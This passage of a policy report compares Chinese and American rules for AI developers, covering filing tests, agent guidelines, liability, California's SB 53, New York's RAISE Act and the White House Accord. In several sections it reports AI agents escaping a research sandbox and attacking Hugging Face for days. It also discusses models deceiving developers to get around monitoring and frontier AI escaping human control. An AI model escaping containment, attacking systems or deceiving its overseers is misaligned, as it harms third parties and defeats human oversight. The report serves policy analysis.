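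One of those other laws, the Cybersecurity Law, became tougher when an amendment took effect in January 2026. It now allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations, and officials can also close a website or revoke a business licence. The amendment added an article on AI, but it mostly commits the state to supporting research and monitoring risks, and places no new requirements on developers.

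The documents differ in legal force. "Binding" in the table means that a company breaks a rule if it ignores the document.

| Document | Date | Status for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Binding |
| Science ethics review measures | In force December 2023 | Binding, on a trial basis |
| Labelling measures and their technical standard | In force September 2025 | Binding |
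| Safety standard for generative AI services | In force November 2025 | Recommended, but officials use it for filing |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Binding |
| AI Safety Governance Frameworks | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Advisory |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Advisory until regulators write specific rules |
| Supreme People's Court opinion | September 2026 | Guides judges but creates no new law |
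| Safety standards and laws covering AI development | Plans reported November 2026 | No text yet |

### Filing a chatbot

In a filing, a provider submits a public AI service to the CAC for assessment. Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires this for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials read that phrase broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. Article 17 does not require providers to file before launch, but in practice the CAC expects them to.

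The article requires a security assessment without specifying how to do one. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the national standards committee TC260 supplied the details in a technical document in March 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a fuller national standard based on that document, took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud company helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

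The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions lists this standard as recommended rather than mandatory. A provider could in theory satisfy Article 17 another way, but ignoring the standard would be risky because its drafters wrote it to support filing and testing.

For a company with a new chatbot, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The company samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source.
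2. It compiles at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week, and at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates every month.
3. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model and has people check the answers. It also runs a check of at least 1,000 questions with software. In both checks, at least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of 31 listed risks.
4. It checks what the model refuses to answer. The model has to turn down at least 95 percent of the questions on forbidden subjects, and no more than 5 percent of the questions it ought to answer.
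5. It sends its results and test materials to the provincial branch of the CAC. Officials there question the model themselves before the application goes to Beijing.
6. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model can usually use a shorter local registration.

The company may run the tests itself or hire an outside assessor. The 90 percent mark applies to the model's own output, so the company can't pass just by putting a filter between a bad model and the user.

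The 5 percent limit on refusals keeps a cautious company from training its chatbot to avoid Chinese politics altogether. The questions the model ought to answer include ones on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so the model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

### What the test covers

The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each of the 31 risks. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the other 870.

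| Category | Risks | Minimum questions | Share of the 1,130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 35% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 40% |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 100 | 9% |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 | 12% |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | 4% |

The first category includes both political risks and ones that regulators in many countries worry about, such as terrorism, pornography and false information. Three of its eight risks are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, and encouraging separatism. These three account for 150 questions, or 13 percent of the required minimum. The political share is therefore between 13 and 35 percent, depending on how one classifies the other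 five.

Most of the remaining questions cover everyday safety, such as whether a chatbot insults women or reveals somebody's address. The list of 31 risks does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or a model that evades human control. A company could put questions about nerve agents under terrorism or harm to people's health, but the standard does not require it to.

The pass mark would also be a poor safeguard against catastrophic misuse. Suppose a company includes 20 questions about nerve agents in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. If the model gave dangerous instructions every time, its score would fall by only about one percentage point, because the test counts an answer that could help kill thousands of people the same as an insult about someone's home town. The separate refusal test might catch some of these answers, but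 only if the company included similar questions in it.

A model that fails the assessment is not ready to launch, but the company is not fined for the failure alone. It can retrain the model and repeat the assessment. After launch, a provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report the problem. Under the standard, companies should also reassess a model after important updates.

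CSET, which translated the standard, questions whether regulators can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. A provider that releases a new version every few weeks has an incentive to treat the repeat assessment as a formality, and it decides for itself which updates are important.

### Labels and ethics review

Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content in two ways. One label is visible or audible to the user, such as a line of text on a picture. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the service that generated the content. A technical standard specifies the formats. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, it is the only mandatory standard of the four on generative AI that took effect in 2025. Labels help people recognise deepfakes but don't stop a model from giving dangerous instructions.

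Measures that the science ministry and other agencies issued in 2023 require universities, research institutes and companies that do ethically sensitive work on AI to set up an ethics committee, which must approve a project before it begins. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include projects to develop algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people's safety or health is at risk.

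These rules can apply to a model that is never released to the public, which makes them the closest thing China has to binding oversight of AI research. But they are a weak check on frontier models, because each institution normally appoints its own committee and the rules don't specify any test for dangerous capabilities. In August 2025 the industry ministry proposed a version written specifically for AI.

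### The guidelines on AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as sending emails or making payments, as well as answering questions. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and China's economic planning agency issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation of China's guidelines for AI agents. The guidelines sort an agent's decisions by how much authority the user has given it. Some decisions only the user can make, some need the user's permission, and some the agent can make itself. In all three cases, users should be able to find out what the agent is doing and overrule it.

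Supervision depends on where people use the agent. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the relevant ministry are to decide which uses to allow, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, officials would rely mostly on companies assessing themselves. Geopolitechs expects agents in finance, healthcare and government to face the strictest treatment. An agent that approves loans might need testing and certification, while one that arranges meetings might need only a log of its actions and a way for users to set permissions.

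Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the guidelines as high-level opinions, which seems right. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), says they "require" developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. But in the translation, that passage appears in a list of technologies for the country to develop. It sets no deadline or penalty, so there is no obvious way for a developer to break it.

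### Liability after harm

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on AI disputes with 24 provisions. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a policy document, which tells judges how to apply existing laws and carries a lot of authority in practice. By default, an injured person has to prove the defendant was at fault. The court chose this rule partly to avoid discouraging innovation.

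Judges are to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, what the company did to prevent harm, and whether the company could have foreseen and controlled the danger. Yablonskaya (2026) writes in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under the official commentary, developers and providers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous. The standard is stricter for AI in physical machines such as robots.

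Gowling WLG, a law firm, says Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service rather than a product, so strict product liability does not apply and a false answer alone does not make the provider liable. A court in Hangzhou dismissed a claim over such an error. But an appeal court in Nanjing held a provider responsible for false claims that damaged a person's reputation, according to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026).

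If an agent deleted a hospital's records, the hospital would have to show that the developer or provider was careless, perhaps because it had ignored earlier reports of the same behaviour. This liability gives companies a reason to look for foreseeable dangers, and a judge might treat an official safety framework as evidence of what a careful company does. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the hospital would probably need internal records to prove its case. The opinion lets judges ask developers for training records in copyright disputes, and a similar rule for safety failures would make fault much easier to prove.

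### Loss of control in official documents

Chinese officials began to write about losing control of AI well before they proposed any rules on it. TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. According to the Reuters report, the framework said it could not be ruled out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

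The second version, in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before that happened. It also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to risks that could threaten human survival.

The third version, published in September 2026, treats the concern as more immediate. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its development outruns their ability to predict and control it. The framework keeps the 2025 principle and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It also calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority".

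Political leaders have used similar language. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", the Reuters report noted.

None of this creates a binding duty for developers. The frameworks are advice, and Xi's remark is a political signal that officials may later turn into rules. Under the recommended filing standard, providers should check models for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave) and prepare emergency measures. But those checks mainly cover tampering and security faults, and a company can do them without considering whether its model would copy itself to another computer.

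A proposal by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also suggests a gap in the law. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI, reported in late 2025 that Zhou wanted the State Council, China's cabinet, to have explicit authority to suspend the development or use of extremely dangerous AI. Zhou considers the existing rules fragmented and unclear about who has authority. The central government could probably stop a company anyway, since few Chinese firms would defy its instructions. But without written conditions for using that power, companies cannot plan for it and outsiders cannot tell when officials would use it.

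### The three cases under Chinese rules

A company that offers a chatbot to people in China must follow nearly all of these rules. It has to file the service, label its output, handle complaints and cooperate with inspectors. It must tell users what the service is for, and the recommended standard calls for telling them its limitations too. It does not have to publish its test results. If an update makes the model much better at planning cyberattacks, the filing standard calls for another internal assessment, but the required questions do not cover cyberattacks.

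The 2023 measures do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". This wording also covers state institutes. The exemption applies no matter how capable the model is. A company could train the most powerful model in China, use it for a year to write code and design its successor, and have no duty to file it with the CAC.

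Other laws still require the company to protect its networks and any personal data it used for that internal model, and the project may need ethics approval. None of these requirements guarantees that a regulator will learn what the model can do. The exemption also covers Chinese developers that serve only foreign users, because Article 2 refers to the public in mainland China. A chatbot made in Hangzhou for customers in Brazil could therefore avoid the filing rules that would apply if it were offered to the public in mainland China.

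It is less clear whether the measures cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The measures apply to anyone who provides a generative AI service to the public, including through a programming interface that lets other software use the model, but they do not mention publishing parameters. DeepSeek clearly has to file the chatbot it runs in China, and the tests for that filing would cover much the same model that it gives away. A laboratory that released a model without running a public service could argue that it had not provided a service.

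A Chinese company that downloads the model and builds a public chatbot with it also becomes a provider, with its own duties. The CAC has no similar authority over users abroad. According to the Reuters report, outside bodies and security researchers would test and audit open models under Chinese standards.

### Strict before launch, weak on catastrophic risk

Some observers regard China as a strict regulator of AI, and the filing system is good evidence for that view. Officials can block a chatbot's release, test the model themselves, demand information about its training, and suspend it later. The tests have numerical pass marks, and the question banks must cover every language the service supports. Because regulators already examine models before launch, they could add questions about biological weapons without creating a new agency. The 2026 agent guidelines extend the same methods to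 systems that act on their own, at least in sensitive sectors.

Others think this control has little to do with catastrophic risk. Their evidence includes the Article 2 exemption and the list of 31 risks. They can also point to the priorities of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential think tank under the industry ministry. In a November 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low priority" because the harm would be severe but seemed unlikely in the near term. AI Safety in China also highlighted CAICT's observation that Chinese tests mainly check compliance with the country's laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

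CAICT's own testing seems to have narrowed for a time. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether models showed an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity". Jeffrey Ding noted in the newsletter ChinAI that an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. One update does not prove that CAICT lost interest in the other subjects, and later that year it tested 15 Chinese coding models for risks including their ability to help with cyberattacks.

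Another institute under the industry ministry began work on a new benchmark in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that it would cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard. If the institute has reused the standard's list, the benchmark may test for the same risks more thoroughly without adding the most dangerous ones.

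A reasonable argument for these priorities is that deepfakes, fraud and leaked data already hurt people, while nobody has yet suffered a catastrophe from an AI system that escaped control. Geopolitechs says many Chinese experts consider such scenarios unrealistic, because people can limit an agent's computing power, money and permissions, or switch it off. This reasoning holds only if the developer has set those limits and they work, and a test for loss of control would check both.

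The evidence supports both readings, which concern different risks. China has strong control over the output of public chatbots but weak formal control over what developers may build. Passing the filing tests shows that a company's model usually avoids forbidden content, but a foreign research partner can learn very little from this about whether the company looks for dangerous capabilities.

Expert advice in China goes further than the law. In November, the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published its experts' recommendation that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. The experts also recommended that developers set limits in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. No regulator has made these measures compulsory.

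AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, says officials plan safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, partly because of concern that advanced AI could escape human control. They also plan legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The rules would likely affect companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Officials have released neither a text nor a timetable, and Beijing's earlier plans moved slowly. The State Council announced an AI law in 2023, but AI Safety in China reported two years later that legislators no longer seemed to regard it as urgent.

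China is also promoting standards abroad. The market regulator said it had led work on 78 international AI standards and had drawn up a guideline on generative AI risks with several other countries, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Its examples of these risks were deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data. International standards are normally voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

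The planned safety standards would affect internal models most if they were mandatory and applied during development. A developer might then have to test a powerful model before its own staff relied on it, even if it never released the model to the public. If the standards are only recommended, or if the legislation copies the Article 2 exemption, companies could still keep their most capable models outside the filing system.

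## What does the United States require of AI developers?

American developers can release a frontier model without government permission. No general federal law requires them to test the model for dangerous abilities or publish the results. The binding rules written specifically for such models come from the states. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027. Both states require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and let the state's attorney general sue a developer that breaks its own policy. The federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises, including an accord that six companies signed in September 2026.

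### Federal law

According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), Congress has made most of its AI law since late 2022 in the annual defence bill. The bill that became law in December 2025 has many safety provisions, but most concern the government's own AI. The Defense Department must write a framework for assessing the major systems it uses, and intelligence agencies must track whether theirs are safe and lawful. The bill also puts new security standards into procurement contracts, which companies that sell AI to the Pentagon will have to meet but companies that sell only to the public will not.

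Older laws also apply to AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against any company that deceives its customers. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that a probe of OpenAI and other developers seemed likely to escalate. These laws let officials act after a company has misled or harmed someone, but they don't tell a developer what to test before it releases a model.

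### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Ten thousand chips that each did a quadrillion calculations a second would take almost four months to reach that number. Most of the law's duties and all of its penalties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

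The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision
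- escaped the control of its developer or user

These are the dangers missing from the 31 risks in China's filing standard.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a written policy on how they measure and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must explain when the developer considers a model dangerous, whether it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages models that only its staff use. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

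California's law constrains large developers mainly by requiring them to comply with their own frameworks. It does not set a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model, and it requires developers to explain their approach to outside testing but not to have any done. If a company promises to have independent biologists test every new model and then skips the test to meet a launch date, the state can seek a penalty. The state would have a much weaker case if the company had promised only to "consider" outside testing, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

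Within weeks, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law. It said OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported in February. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance".

Much of what developers tell the state stays secret. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and the public has no right to see incident reports or the summaries on internal use. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents without naming the companies.

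SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and SB 53 does not protect anyone for talking to a journalist.

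The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue and close to the top fine under China's Cybersecurity Law. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

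SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
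- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The complaint's opening account does not suggest that the attack injured anyone, so only the clause on deception might apply. A prosecutor could argue that agents that escaped a research environment got around OpenAI's controls, but would also have to show that they did it by deceiving OpenAI. Under this definition, a developer does not necessarily have to tell the state even if its model spends days breaking into another company's computers.

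### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought the original bill lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two states now require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The table, based on the final text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, shows where they differ.

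| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident happened |
| Summaries on internal use | Quarterly, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
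| Registration | None | Every two years, with a list of major owners |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for safety staff | No specific protection |

New York's registration rule is the closest to a licence in either state. A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official has to decide whether the model is safe. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

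The law also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this office as one of the main improvements on California's law. The office can require further disclosures by regulation, so New York's rules could become stricter without another legislative vote.

Like China's 2023 measures, the RAISE Act can leave state institutions uncovered. It applies only to nongovernmental developers, and it exempts academic research on AI at New York's accredited universities. A federal laboratory that trained a frontier model would not have to give New York a framework or incident reports.

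### Federal attempts to override state law

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that federal agencies can't either, and has contested every federal move to override the states since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

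Congress can override state law, and two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed doing so in June 2026. Their draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into permanent law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

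The bipartisan federal draft would have preempted state laws for three years, but it would also have required audits, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not. That might have been a good trade for reducing catastrophic risk. Yet House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). As of early December, the state laws had not been preempted. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, although a federal standard has become more likely.

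Companies can also challenge state laws in court. Elon Musk's xAI has sued to block another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and the Fifth by forcing the company to give up trade secrets. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj warns that developers could use the same arguments against other transparency rules. SB 53 would be an obvious target, though a trade-secret claim should be harder to win because SB 53 allows redactions.

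### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

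1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
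4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

On paper, the Accord is stricter than SB 53 because a company has to bring in an outside auditor, not just describe its policy on outside testing. But it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to the Accord, laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, have not signed it.

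The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after its AI task force met the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The five commitments also don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

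It is hard to confirm a report that, on the day of the signing, the Senate blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews. Mascellino does not mention a vote, and neither does *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), a detailed account of that day's AI news in Washington. Either way, no federal law required such reviews in December.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

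The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the federal body that tests frontier models. It began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the department renamed it and told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The Center tests unreleased American models only if their developers agree. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, which gave the government access to their major new models before and after release. The Center can tell a company about a weakness and suggest how to fix it, but the 2025 mandate gave it no power to demand a model, inspect a company's records or delay a launch. China's internet regulator has all three powers over public chatbots. The Center doesn't need permission to test open-weight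 models, and has tested Chinese ones.

### Courts, investors, the press and resignations

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows how much courts can add to these rules. The state served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

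Older laws can also reach everyday harms that SB 53 does not cover. In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under a state law against deceptive business practices, alleging among other things that minors had become addicted to ChatGPT. No court has ruled on these claims. If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would affect the company far more than a $1 million penalty.

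US securities law requires a company that wants to sell shares to the public to disclose its serious risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Basu reported that Anthropic warned in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning protects the company from lawsuits as much as it informs the public, and the company can carry on as before after giving it.

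Journalists can uncover what companies don't disclose. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. SB 53 would not have made those warnings public, since it doesn't require a company to publish disagreements among its staff.

Resignations that draw attention may still provide little information. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and posted a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Sharma wrote about pressure to set aside what matters most, but described no specific incident that a regulator could investigate.

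### The three cases under American rules

A large American developer can release a new chatbot the day it finishes its own tests, as long as it publishes the required report by then. No official examines the model first. If the chatbot later proves dangerous, a state has to persuade a court to restrict it, whereas China's regulator can suspend a service by order.

Unlike China's filing rules, American rules cover models that a company uses only internally. In California, a large developer's framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments. These duties did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, which involved experimental models. The summaries cover only what the developer has chosen to assess, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to run its own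 tests.

SB 53 covers open-weight models. It defines releasing a model to include letting others copy or modify it, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's parameters must provide the same report as one that launches a chatbot. A start-up that downloads the model and removes its safeguards would probably have no obligations under the law, because it did not use enough computing power to count as a frontier developer.

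The RAISE Act applies to models that operate even partly in New York, wherever the developer is based. Alibaba might therefore have to publish a framework if one of its models exceeded the computing threshold and ran on servers in Manhattan. New York could struggle to collect a penalty from a Chinese company with few American assets.

| Case | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | The developer publishes a safety report at launch. No official approves the model. | The provider tests the model and files it before launch. Officials can refuse or suspend it. |
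| Internal model | A large developer sends California confidential risk summaries. | The filing rules do not apply. Some projects need ethics approval. |
| Open-weight model | The developer publishes the same report as for a chatbot. | The filing rules clearly apply only if someone also offers the model as a public service. |

The US duties listed here apply to companies above the thresholds. Almost none would apply to a US military laboratory that uses its model only internally, much as China's filing requirement does not apply to a Chinese defence laboratory.

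### Voluntary rules and publicity

Some people think voluntary rules work when companies have a reputation to protect. The leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, as California's legislature noted in SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during testing, even though SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the worst of these cases. Two months after the Accord, the six companies accepted dates for carrying it out. According to Basu, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

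Critics say that promises don't bind developers unless breaking them carries a penalty. The California legislature credited the leading developers in SB 53, but it found in the same passage that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail, so it made reporting compulsory. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. If the state is right, the company missed the signs of an escape for weeks despite that promise, and the victim had to raise the alarm.

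Publicity seems to have done more to get companies to admit to incidents than to prevent them. It also depends on someone noticing the incident. Hugging Face had security staff and good reason to speak up, but if a model quietly copied files inside its own developer's network, there might be no outside victim to report it.

The critics are right about the Accord but wrong about American rules as a whole, because California can enforce the Accord's promises against a company that writes them into its published framework. If a company pledged in its framework to have an outside auditor check its controls and then never hired one, the state's attorney general could sue, although the White House could not.

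## Do state ties loosen or tighten oversight of a lab?

A Chinese state institute has to file a public chatbot with regulators, just as a private company does. State ties can still change how closely anyone supervises a lab. A government that funds a lab can ask to see its work at any time, but it may be reluctant to expose faults in a project it paid for. For a private company, the main question is whether it can refuse when officials want its data or help.

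### Three Chinese laboratories

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, or Shanghai AI Lab, is a state-backed institute that builds large models and studies their risks. Its directors have come from business. Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of SenseTime, led it until 2023. Zhou Bowen took over in April 2024 after senior jobs at IBM and the online retailer JD.com, according to Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, which also lists Zhou as the founder of the company Frontis.ai.

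Officials probably have to approve the lab's choice of director, as they do at some other institutes. In January 2025 the Pudong New Area Science, Technology and Economic Commission, part of a district government in Shanghai, allowed another research institute to appoint a university vice-president as its chair. In its letter, the commission mentioned the candidate's knowledge of chemistry and biomedicine and the institute's fit with local industry.

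The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is harder to classify. Stanford HAI groups it with non-profit and university labs, while Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) calls it state-backed. Both descriptions fit, since a non-profit can depend on government funding.

Xidian University's radar laboratory has a much closer tie to the armed forces than DeepSeek does. The defence bodies that supervise the laboratory's research are also likely to use the results. DeepSeek has no such supervisor. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs the company, and officials deal with it mostly as regulators.

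| | Shanghai AI Lab | Xidian's radar laboratory | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its leaders | Probably the government bodies that back it | Probably the university, with defence officials | The company's owners |
| Who reviews its research | Its funders and, for sensitive work, an ethics committee | The university and defence bodies | Its managers and, for sensitive work, an ethics committee |
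| Which public rules apply | Filing and labelling, if it offers a public service | Filing and labelling in theory, but its work is not for the public | Filing and labelling |
| What outsiders can learn | Papers, open-weight models and some safety research | Papers that the laboratory chooses to publish | Papers and open-weight models |

On most of these points, Shanghai AI Lab resembles DeepSeek more than it resembles the radar laboratory. In August 2023 its Intern model was in the first group of AI services that the internet regulator cleared for the public, along with models from Baidu and SenseTime. Foreign scientists can also download and test Intern models, as they can with DeepSeek's.

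A defence laboratory that tracks aircraft has no chatbot to file with regulators, and some of the laws that apply to the other two treat the military separately. For example, the Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, the Party and state body that commands the armed forces. The commission may have strict rules for military AI, but foreign partners cannot count on seeing them.

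### Supervision by an owner

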